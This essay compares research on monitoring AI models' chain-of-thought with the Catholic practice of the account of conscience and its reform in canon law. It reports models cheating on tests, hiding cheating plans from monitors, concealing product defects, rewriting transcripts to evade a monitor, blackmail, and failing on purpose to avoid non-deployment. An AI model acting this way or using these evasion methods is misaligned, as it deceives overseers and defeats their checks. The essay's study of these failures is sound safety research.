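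This reward has a loophole. A model could write innocent-sounding reasoning before every cheat and a plan to cheat before every piece of honest work. That would also earn one full bit, but it would fool any monitor that read the words literally. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the attempts, so that training focuses on the vaguer reasoning. No monitor takes part, so the model gets no practice at evading one. This distinguishes the method from rewarding or penalising a model for what its reasoning discloses.

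The clearest results come from two models that other training had taught to hide their reasoning. One is the coding model described above. The other is a customer-service model that Haskins and colleagues trained to conceal product defects, and then trained on documents describing a monitor that would get it shut down if its reasoning showed the concealment. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, but the model learned to hide its reasoning anyway. The Roman Ritual warns confessors of a similar risk, that imprudent questions can teach young penitents sins they did not know about.

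| Measure | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: cheats on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: solves the problem properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding model: share of cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: share of other programs it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer-service model: denies a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-service model: share of denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

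Longer reasoning does not explain the gains on the coding model. When the researchers rewarded the model only for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught 3.9 per cent of its cheats. The model sometimes copied its finished program into its reasoning, which would make cheats easier to catch, but deleting the copies lowered the catch rate only from 37.4 to 35.6 per cent. The customer-service figures vary more between measurements. In another measurement by Anwar and colleagues, the share of denials caught rose from about 32 to 63 per cent, still a large gain but far below 93 per cent.

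They also tried the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning had lost detail when they trained it to be brief. That training had lowered its monitorability score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 per cent. Here a plain reward for length did about as well, probably because the missing steps were harmless and the model only needed more length to include them.

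Monitoring also improved for models that had not been damaged first. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether a small DeepSeek model would give a safe answer. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent, even though the reasoning became shorter. Two similar tests showed gains of about five points each.

The results are encouraging, but the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the coding model's remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through further training or hold for a model actively trying to evade monitors. They also expect the method to require a lot of computation for agents that take many steps, because it scores each action against many alternative pieces of reasoning.

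### Revelation and replacement

The coding model's figures improved in two ways. In one, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, the model still cheats but now writes its plan where a monitor can see it. In the other, replacement, the model reasons differently and does something else, such as solving the problem. The training doesn't inherently favour either outcome, and moves the model towards whichever is easier to reach from where it starts.

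The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much replacement and revelation each contributed. Before the new training, about 85 of every 100 programs were cheats that the monitor missed. Afterwards, about 17 were. If the model had cheated at the new, lower rate but hidden its cheating as well as before, the number would have been about 26. So replacement accounts for about 59 of the drop of 68, and revelation for the other nine or ten. The experiment with swapped reasoning supports this estimate, since the original model could already write correct code when given the right reasoning.

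The penalty on private codes also limits how much the model changes. When Anwar and colleagues removed it, the customer-service model stopped denying defects. This was pure replacement, and it left the monitor with no denials to catch. On the science questions, removing the penalty cut the compressed model's accuracy from 46.6 to 27.4 per cent and made its reasoning nearly four times as long.

Theonas would have been delighted with replacement, because he wanted Serapion to stop stealing. If the boy had kept taking biscuits but admitted it each time, Theonas would have only partly succeeded. A developer who wants a better-behaved model may also welcome replacement. But a developer investigating what a model has been doing needs revelation, and training that mostly replaces the behaviour will destroy the evidence. Keeping a copy of the original model and questioning that copy would be sensible.

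### Easier to monitor, but no more dependent on the reasoning

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning influences the answer more. On HarmBench and the two similar tests, cutting the reasoning short changed the chance of an unsafe answer no more after the new training than before it. The monitor improved because the small DeepSeek model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. Before the training, 68.8 per cent of the pieces of partial reasoning that came before a safe answer on HarmBench expressed such a plan. After the training 23.6 per cent did, and the monitor's false alarms fell by more than half. The model may well have been deciding whether to refuse before it wrote anything, both before and after the training, but after it the reasoning matched the decision more often.

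Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and proper format. Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in such training even though it isn't rewarded, which is the "free gift" of the title. Xiong and colleagues found that this rise depends on the training tasks. Training on varied tasks helped, as did training on tasks that require following precise instructions. Training one of the models on science questions alone slightly lowered its monitorability on science questions.

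They then looked inside the models for an explanation by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it chooses the next one. Attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to be lower when monitorability was higher, the opposite of what we would expect if monitorability had risen because the answer depended more on the reasoning. Attention to the prompt, from both the reasoning and the answer, rose with monitorability. The models' responses also became more predictable.

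This makes sense because most of the tests were hint tests. A model that attends closely to the prompt will tend to mention whatever is in it, including the hint, and so will score well even if the hint affected the answer directly and the reasoning played no part. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a score could create a false sense of monitorability.

Their own check partly contradicts that worry. They replaced the conclusion of the model's finished reasoning with a different one and tested whether its answer changed to match. For the larger of the two models, Qwen3-4B, versions that scored well on the hint tests usually followed the altered reasoning too, so their answers seemed to depend on what they had written. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed in mathematics but often disagreed on general questions. Attention is also only a rough guide to what causes an answer. A developer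 whose model starts scoring better on hint tests should run the same check, since it takes little work and directly tests whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

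## What happened when superiors governed by what they were told?

A hermit who told an elder his thoughts risked embarrassment, but he had no career that the elder could help or harm. By the sixteenth century, the person who heard a Jesuit's thoughts might also decide where he lived, what he studied and whether he became a priest. Other communities copied the arrangement, and Rome spent the second half of the nineteenth century trying to undo it.

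### From guidance to government

In some monasteries, what a monk disclosed was already being passed to his superiors during the first thousand years, a period in which Dee's *Manifestation of Conscience* finds no purpose for disclosure except the disciple's own progress. The Rule of the Master, from about Benedict's time, tells a monk to reveal his temptations to the official set over him, who must refer the matter to the abbot. The officials also had to ask, in case a monk kept quiet out of simplicity or shame.

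Bonaventure wanted superiors to use what they knew of their friars to share out burdens. He compared these superiors to Aaron and his sons, the priests in the Book of Numbers who assign each man of a Levite clan his load when the Israelites move their sanctuary. The Jesuit psychiatrist James Gill says Bonaventure made the point almost in passing (*A Jesuit's Account of Conscience*, 1977).

Three centuries later Ignatius built it into the law of his order. Gill counts four changes:

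- Jesuits gave the account at fixed intervals.
- They gave it to the superior or a confessor, and Ignatius never mentions the spiritual father.
- It had to be thorough enough for the superior to know the whole man, including his temptations, his virtues and the faults he was most inclined to.
- The superior could use it to govern both the man and the order.

### Sending the right man

Ignatius had a practical reason for this. Monks mostly stayed in one house and followed a common timetable, whereas Jesuits went wherever the order sent them and did almost any kind of work. His Constitutions, the order's founding law, say that a superior who knows his men can avoid exposing them to dangers or labours greater than they could bear "with a spirit of love".

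Suppose a provincial, who governs the Jesuits of a region, has to send one man to live alone in a distant city. Two men seem equally able, but one has told the provincial that he drinks when he is lonely. The provincial can send the other man and keep this one in a large house, without telling anyone why. If the man had not mentioned his drinking, he might have been sent and come to harm.

But the provincial has a great deal of power over the man who is talking to him. The canon lawyer José Luis Sánchez-Girón Renedo writes in *Sentido y finalidad de un privilegio relativo al c.630* (2006) that a Jesuit's entry to the order, studies, vows, ordination, house and work all depend on a superior's decision. Superiors have advisers but need not follow their advice, and the order's law leaves much to their judgment.

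Sánchez-Girón Renedo is a Jesuit and defends the practice, but he warns members against using the account to govern themselves by telling some things and hiding others to get the posting they want. He presumably gives this warning because some members are tempted to do so.

Sánchez-Girón Renedo also rules out punishing a man for what he discloses. A superior may still make a decision the man dislikes because of the disclosure, which Sánchez-Girón Renedo does not count as a sanction. Deciding who should do a job is indeed different from punishing a past fault. But a man who admits that he drinks and then doesn't get the post he hoped for may not feel the difference, and may say less next year.

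Saying less can also count against a Jesuit, because superiors may consider how open he is when they choose his work and decide how much freedom to give him. If a Jesuit in training can't learn to be open, his superiors should tell him he ought not to stay.

Secrecy protects the speaker, but it also makes the superior harder to check. He may act on what he has heard but may not reveal it, even to his advisers, so he sometimes has to stand by a decision without giving his reasons. Sánchez-Girón Renedo admits that this can make Jesuit government more secretive than that of other orders. The superior can explain himself to the man concerned, but nobody else can judge whether he used the information fairly.

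### Telling the same superior twice

The Constitutions allowed a Jesuit to give his account inside confession, which caused trouble for centuries. Church law came to forbid superiors to govern by what they heard in confession. Some people therefore argued that any Jesuit could prevent his superiors from using his disclosures in governing by making them in confession. The order's general congregation, its highest lawmaking body, abolished the option in 1995 because it defeated the purpose of the account.

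Reserved sins raised a related problem, because an ordinary confessor could not absolve them without the superior's permission. The historian Jean-Pascal Gay, in *Les cas réservés dans la Compagnie de Jésus au XVIIe siècle*, shows that Jesuits valued the system partly because superiors learned from it what was going on. A confessor who asked for permission did not have to name the penitent, but in a small house the superior could easily guess. In 1645 the general congregation therefore let confessors in small houses absolve without asking, and send the penitent to the provincial instead of the local superior.

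Members of the order also sometimes objected to the account of conscience. In 1622 Cristóbal García answered that a man who enters religious life freely gives up his natural rights for his own spiritual gain, so the duty to disclose does him no wrong. He also insisted that the account was entirely separate from confession, so the order was not breaking the seal of confession, the priest's absolute duty of secrecy, in order to govern. Gay notices the odd result that a Jesuit might have to tell the same superior the same fault twice, once as a penitent and once as a subject. The superior could act only on what he heard outside confession.

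García's argument from consent is somewhat persuasive, because Jesuits tell candidates about the duty before they join. But a man who joins at twenty can't know what he will have to disclose at forty, or to whom.

### Complaints from the convents

The practice spread well beyond the Jesuits. In 1603 Pope Clement VIII required novices to open their hearts to their novice master every day, and many newer congregations then wrote some form of the account into their own rules. Pie de Langogne, a French Capuchin friar, wrote in the early 1890s in *L'ouverture de conscience, les confessions et communions dans les communautés* that the old orders, such as the Benedictines and Dominicans, had resisted the practice. He said that most congregations of women, and some of men who were not priests, had borrowed rules meant for orders of priests. He thought trust regulated in such detail was bound to look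 like trust on command.

Rome at first approved these rules, but later limited the disclosure to outward breaches of the rule, then made it optional, then began to add warnings. In 1863 it told a congregation of nursing sisters to remove the practice from their constitutions entirely because abuses had developed.

The most useful account of those abuses comes from a priest known as Father Jean du Sacré-Cœur, who published a book in 1877 in favour of nuns taking direction from their mothers superior. Pie de Langogne quotes his list of what could go wrong. A superior might demand to hear the most secret sins, in detail that even confessors approached with caution. She might settle moral questions without the training to do so, and leave the priest only to give absolution. She might repeat what she had heard, or use it "as a means of administration" and treat each sister accordingly. All this,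 he says, pushed nuns towards concealment and hypocrisy.

Sánchez-Girón Renedo reports that some superiors also favoured members who gave the account voluntarily and discriminated against those who did not. A nun in such a house would have had good reason to disclose something and to choose carefully what she disclosed.

The Spanish Jesuit José Mach reported that one mother superior went so far as to refuse her nuns weekly confession, on the grounds that the account of conscience made up for it.

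None of these writers says how common the abuses were. Pie de Langogne calls Mach's case an exception and treats much of Father Jean's list as exceptional too. The people who complained to Rome were presumably the unhappiest. But Father Jean had good reason to play the abuses down, so critics probably didn't make them up.

### What the decree of 1890 forbade

Pope Leo XIII approved the decree *Quemadmodum* in December 1890. It covered all women's congregations and those men's congregations that had no priests. It named three abuses by superiors. They had turned a permitted disclosure into an inner examination that belonged to the sacrament of penance. They had refused an outside confessor even to subjects who badly needed one. They had also allowed or forbidden communion as they pleased.

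The decree describes a single superior examining a nun's conscience, deciding whether the nun could talk to anyone else, and controlling whether she received communion. A nun in that position could hardly keep anything back, and had nobody to tell if the superior misused her disclosures. The charge that superiors used disclosures to hand out work or favours comes from Father Jean and later writers; the decree does not mention it.

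The decree cancelled every rule on disclosure in these congregations, even rules that Rome had approved in the most solemn form, and ordered superiors to delete them from their books. It forbade superiors to seek disclosures by command, advice, fear, threats or flattery, and told subjects to report any superior who tried. A superior could no longer ask why a nun wanted another confessor, or even show annoyance at the request. The confessor would decide about communion, except where someone had caused scandal or committed a grave public fault since her last confession. Every house had to read the decree aloud once a year.

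Canon lawyers who wrote about the later version of the rule explained that advice had to be banned along with threats because a suggestion from someone with legal power over a person is hard to refuse, however kindly she makes it. Pie de Langogne wrote that the law applied even to communities that had never had any abuses, because it was also there to prevent them.

The decree still allowed members to open their hearts to a superior if they did so of their own accord.

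### The rule for everyone, and the exception

The first Code of Canon Law, published in 1917, extended the ban to superiors who were priests. Its canon 530 forbade all religious superiors to induce a subject to disclose his conscience. According to commentators, a superior could ask how a man was doing his job and whether he kept the rule, but not about his temptations, anxieties or prayer. If the superior asked anyway, the man could refuse to answer.

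The law on using a voluntary disclosure also seems to have tightened. William Fanning's 1910 encyclopedia article, also called *Manifestation of Conscience*, says that a superior could use one to rearrange outward matters for the subject's inner good, because he could presume that the subject silently agreed. A subject who disagreed had to object. In Sánchez-Girón Renedo's account of the present law, the superior may not take the disclosure into account at all unless the member expressly permits it, so members no longer have to notice a misuse to prevent it.

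The Jesuits made their account voluntary in 1918 to comply with canon 530. Five years later their head, Włodzimierz Ledóchowski, asked Pope Pius XI to confirm what the Constitutions said about it, and the pope did so on 29 June 1923. This made the account compulsory again, and Sánchez-Girón Renedo knows of no other order with the same exemption. He thinks the pope probably accepted that the Jesuits' way of governing depended on the account, and he doubts that the pope granted the exemption because the order was free of abuses.

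The exemption still stands. Every Jesuit gives an account to his provincial at least once a year. *Part VI* of the Society of Jesus' current rules, which covers members' personal lives, forbids anyone to reveal what a man has disclosed unless he expressly consents. It also says that the duty to give the account never binds under pain of sin. A Jesuit with good reason to distrust his superior can ask a higher superior to let him give his account to someone else.

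For everyone else, the rule is now in canon 630 §5 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* of 1983, whose history Jacques Bagnoud has traced. The canon keeps both parts of the decree. Members are to approach their superiors with trust and may freely open their minds to them, but superiors may not induce them in any way to disclose their consciences.

### Who may hear and who may decide

Canon lawyers describe the danger as a confusion of two forums. The internal forum covers matters of conscience, which a person discusses with a confessor or spiritual director. The external forum covers public government, where superiors appoint, promote and dismiss people. The 1983 Code separates the two with rules about who may hear a secret and who may take part in a decision.

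Suppose a student for the priesthood drinks in secret and has told only his confessor or his spiritual director.

| Canon | Rule | Effect for the student |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Nobody may ask the spiritual director or confessors for their opinion when deciding on ordination or dismissal | The people who know about the drinking have no say in whether he becomes a priest |
| 984 §1 | A confessor may not use what he learns in confession to the penitent's detriment, even if nobody could find out | The confessor can't quietly arrange a worse outcome for him |
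| 984 §2 | A person in authority may not use in external government what he has ever learned about sins in confession | If the confessor later becomes his superior, he still can't act on it |
| 985 | A seminary rector or novice master may not hear the confessions of students living in the same house, unless they freely ask in a particular case | The man who runs the seminary will normally not be the one who hears about it |

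The rector can still deal with the drinking. If he finds bottles, or the student keeps missing morning prayers, he can investigate and dismiss him, but he has to rely on evidence from outside the internal forum.

Because of this separation, a seminary may ordain a man whose director is sure he is unfit. The director can urge him to leave but can't warn the rector. The Code accepts that risk, and there is a good practical reason to accept it. If students knew that the rector would consult their director before ordination, those with the most serious problems would probably stop telling the director about them.

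The Jesuit account doesn't fit neatly into either forum. It is private and secret, as in the internal forum, but the superior may act on it in the external forum. Canon 984 also makes it easier to see why the Jesuits abolished the option of giving the account in confession. A superior who heard it there would never have been allowed to use what he learned about a man's sins.

### Gill's inquiry among American Jesuits

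In the mid-1970s Gill tried to find out how the account was working. He wrote to every American provincial, and all answered. He also asked Jesuits in every North American province and nine other countries seven questions, mostly in conversation and sometimes by informal questionnaire.

Few of the provincials followed a formal outline. Most sent a letter before their annual visit to say what they hoped to discuss, and asked mainly about a man's inner life: his prayer, hopes, loneliness and feelings about success. Gill says an "overwhelming number" of the Jesuits he asked found that the account made them think about their own growth, feel known and feel that they belonged. It also raised their self-esteem, which surprised him.

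The evidence is weak. Gill does not say how many men he asked or how many gave each answer. He writes that opinions ranged from fully positive to fully negative, which is hard to reconcile with an overwhelming number. He was a Jesuit who had admired the practice for thirty years, and he asked other Jesuits about it face to face. His sample would have excluded men who had left the order because of how a superior treated them.

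He also reports very little about government. One of his questions was whether the account was useful in governing the order, but he does not give the answers. Near the end he urges superiors to tell their men how they have used it, which suggests that many of the men did not know.

Gill advised superiors to save reprimands for another occasion. Most provincials had said nothing about using the conversation to raise faults or complaints, and Gill thought they were wise to keep such things out. A man who spends the hour wondering what painful news is coming at the end will become defensive, which can damage communication permanently and make him avoid the next account.

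This advice is a psychiatrist's judgment, not a finding, and the provincials' silence doesn't show that they kept reprimands out of the conversation. The advice is still sensible, because it's hard to confide in someone while expecting a reprimand. But moving the reprimand to another day does little to reduce what the man risks by confiding, because the same provincial will still decide his next job.

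### Abuse of conscience

The Catholic Church has returned to the subject in recent years, largely because of its sexual abuse scandals. Theologians now write about "abuse of conscience", in which someone entrusted with another person's spiritual care claims God's own authority over that person's decisions. The Conférence des évêques de France (2023), the French bishops' conference, published the work of nine groups it had set up, including one that studied confession and spiritual direction as settings where abuse had happened. García Herrería (2025), in *Matteo Visioli, on abuses of power and conscience*, interviews Visioli, a canon lawyer and former Vatican official, about recent reforms of the Code of Canon Law meant to prevent such abuses. Visioli says the Church now recognises problems it did not see before.

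In *Abus spirituels*, the theologian Doris Reisinger argues that religious life is especially vulnerable to spiritual abuse. She says that founders such as Marcial Maciel of the Legionaries of Christ chose religious life because it let them attract idealistic young people, make them dependent and exploit them. She wants solid reforms of canon law as well as a change of culture.

Her argument points to a gap in canon 630. The canon forbids a superior to induce disclosure, so it works best against one who asks, hints or threatens. But a young member who believes her superior speaks for God may tell him everything without being asked, and the canon treats that disclosure as freely given.

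## Should a model be trained on what its reasoning reveals?

Father Jean du Sacré-Cœur believed that mothers superior who used what their nuns told them to govern drove the nuns to conceal things. An AI developer can use what a model discloses even more directly, because it can score the model's reasoning and train on the score. But if the developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and only stop mentioning it.

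### What a penalty teaches

Suppose that each time the model tries to repair the delivery-date function, it scores 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and loses 1 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. An honest repair passes one time in five.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.2 | 0.2 |
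| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, a cheat scores the same whether or not the model writes about it. The penalty makes the silent cheat the best choice by a wide margin. Adding a second monitor that reads the code may not change this. If it caught half of the silent cheats, they would still average 0.5, well above the honest repair. An honest attempt scores higher on average only when the model can succeed honestly more often than it can cheat unnoticed, so the penalty works best on tasks where the model least needs to cheat.

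In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat on the tests. Another model monitored its reasoning, and the researchers lowered the first model's score when the monitor found signs of cheating. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it, the model hid its intention from the monitor and still cheated at a substantial rate. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a somewhat worse-behaved model in return for reasoning they can still monitor. They called this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

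The penalty is tempting because the model's behavior improves at first. A developer who watched only the monitor's alarms would see fewer of them as the behavior improved, and fewer still as the model learned to hide its misbehavior.

Anthropic tested how well one of its monitors withstands this sort of practice, and described the results in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. It took transcripts of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to catch. Given a single try, the model lowered the detection rates by between 1 and 60 per cent, but the monitor still rated every cheat as a severe issue. Given up to 50 tries, and allowed to read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40 per cent of the cheats rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not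 train against this monitor. A developer that did would give its model far more than 50 tries, though the model would see only the monitor's scores and not its reasons.

### The norm against grading reasoning

In July 2025 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. By January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was recommending a more definite norm, that developers should, all else equal, "prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice'". The Forum also does not recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because a company that expected the public to read it would be under pressure to tidy it up. However, outsiders have less to check if the reasoning isn't published.

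The norm is much weaker than the decree of 1890. Nobody enforces it, and a model has nobody to complain to, so outsiders learn of a breach only if the developer looks for it and publishes what it finds.

A developer that follows the norm can still act on what it reads. If the delivery-date model writes that the tests check only three dates, the developer can add more dates, which removes the reason to cheat without penalising the model for mentioning the gap. Anthropic works roughly this way. When its monitors find cheating during training, it tries to repair the faulty task or scoring rule. For subtler problems, such as a model resorting to blackmail, it looks for the root cause, then builds a separate test that recreates the problem, and draws its training material from a third source. It keeps the original monitors out of this process so that they remain an independent check. The work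 on blackmail took several months.

Repairing tasks also puts some pressure on the reasoning. If a developer repairs every task whose loophole the model writes about, the remaining loopholes will be those the model exploits without mentioning them. But this pressure is presumably much weaker than that from a penalty, because people make a limited number of repairs, while a training procedure adjusts the model after every batch of attempts.

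### Anthropic's accidents

Anthropic also disclosed in its April report that it had broken the norm by mistake. A technical error had given the code that scores attempts access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

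Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In one test, the model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of runs with long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. The rise is small, and a more capable model might have achieved it without the training error.

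Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports at least two independent incidents. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood was more worried about the company's procedures than about these models. It estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours.

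The arithmetic supports Redwood on the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, someone who inspects 100 at random has about a one in 4,000 chance of finding no faulty ones (0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002). If an error affects 0.01 per cent of samples, the same inspection has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a random episode and checks whether the score changes.

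Redwood also doubts that the accidents explain why Anthropic's models, in its judgment, write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. It suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so that training on the answers also changes the reasoning. The models may also have inherited this tendency, since Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older models, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

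### OpenAI's disclosure

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI, which seemed to have avoided the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically, ran it over its past training, and found the same mistake there. Its post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, covers several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For the latter, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training samples.

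OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but did not repeat the much larger training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded models' reasoning, nearly always on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

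Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have felt about using the affected models. Most of the remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those. The share of all training samples marked down would be:

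0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 in a million

(The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) A grader that changed its scores so rarely would look the same as one that ignored the reasoning. The monitorability score wouldn't fall either, because the model would still write out its other plans. But 15 in a million adds up in a very large training run. Redwood guesses that this run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the marked-down samples would contain about 150 million. Most published research on how fast training damages monitorability has used far less training than that, so nobody can say whether it would be enough to cause damage.

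Redwood estimates about a 3 per cent chance that the error suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had the wrong goals. That is a serious loss for a developer that uses reasoning to learn what its models are like, though less so for one that only wants to stop harmful acts.

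Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning will not be enough to keep that reasoning monitorable. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, as *astra is hard to monitor* describes, but OpenAI denies that direct pressure on the model's reasoning caused the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning, although OpenAI had found in March that control declined with further reinforcement learning. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

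### Confession as a second output

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed asking the model for a separate disclosure instead of grading its reasoning. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
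3. The model lists the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed. It says whether the answer followed each one, and adds any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, meaning how complete and accurate it is.
5. Training applies that score to the confession alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the score of the answer.

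The judge is another model and can be fooled, just like the grader of the original answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) still expect honest confessions, and they give an example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. On a hard coding problem, a model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a program that passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge 50 per cent of the time. But the model can admit the cheat by pointing to the line of code responsible, which is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting earns more than denying.

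The two outputs' scores have to stay separate. To see why, suppose we add them, with each output earning 1 if it succeeds and the judge accepting a true report 80 per cent of the time.

| What the model does | Score for the answer | Score for the confession | Total | Total if admitting a cheat cancelled the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports accurately | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
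| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If admitting a cheat cost the model the reward for its answer, cheating and denying it would become the best strategy of the three.

### How well confessions worked

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke kinds of bad behaviour it had not been trained on. In an average of 4.4 per cent of cases, the model broke its instructions and did not confess. This appears to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the share of violations it did not confess was higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

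A more telling experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter with sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly every failure. This supports the idea that a judge too weak to find a fault can still recognise one that the model points out.

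OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. The disciple with the seven crowns likewise could not report what he did not think had happened. Confession training doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards the model for reporting what it believes it did.

On one test, confessions appeared to get worse with training. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures to confess and found that in most of them the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. They describe these as borderline cases, but the developer most needs to know the motive, since wrong answers are visible without a confession.

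Confessions have some advantages over reading the reasoning. They worked even when the model wrote no reasoning, so they might still work if the way models think changes. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model cheated, so a developer can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on special honesty tests. But a confession mostly covers what the developer thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to monitors in the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In many of those tests, a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Many of the tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, which a model wouldn't report as a violation.

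### A model that can predict its judge

Admitting faults works as a strategy because the model can't reliably predict which lies will succeed. A far more capable model might be able to. Suppose it has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a one in 1,000 chance of noticing. If it admits a few trivial faults and leaves out the tampering, it will get full marks 99.9 per cent of the time. If it explains the tampering, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the explanation as wrong. The honest confession would then score an average of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.999 for the evasive one.

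The developer could punish concealment more heavily, but the punishment would rarely be applied. To make honesty pay in this example, the penalty for a discovered omission would have to be more than 49 times the full reward:

0.999 − 0.001 × penalty < 0.95, so penalty > 49

A bonus for admitting something serious works much better. Just over 5 per cent of the reward would be enough, because the model would receive the bonus in most cases where it confessed. But the developer would be rewarding serious admissions and would have to check that they were true, since rewards can encourage false ones, as when Serapion's visitor accused himself of every crime because monks admired people who did.

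A bonus also does nothing when the judge can't follow the explanation at all. So the method looks promising for models whose cheats a judge can understand once it sees them, but doubtful for models whose cheats are well beyond the judge's understanding. It is also hard to test in advance. A developer can check whether a model confesses to the kinds of misconduct it commits, but not whether it would confess to serious sabotage if it has never committed any.

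### Confession and the two forums

OpenAI compares its method to the confessional because the model's admissions don't count against it in training. Canon law similarly forbids a superior from using what he learned about sins in confession when he governs. In both cases, the authority can still act on outside evidence. For example, the ordinary grader may penalize cheating that appears in the answer itself.

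The analogy fails first because the model keeps what it gained by misbehaving, whereas Serapion put the biscuit on the floor when he confessed. Barak and colleagues compare confession to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and still keep the reward for what it did. In the table above, cheating and admitting it earns the most, so this training gives the model no reason to stop cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, so a developer needs some other way to make the model behave better.

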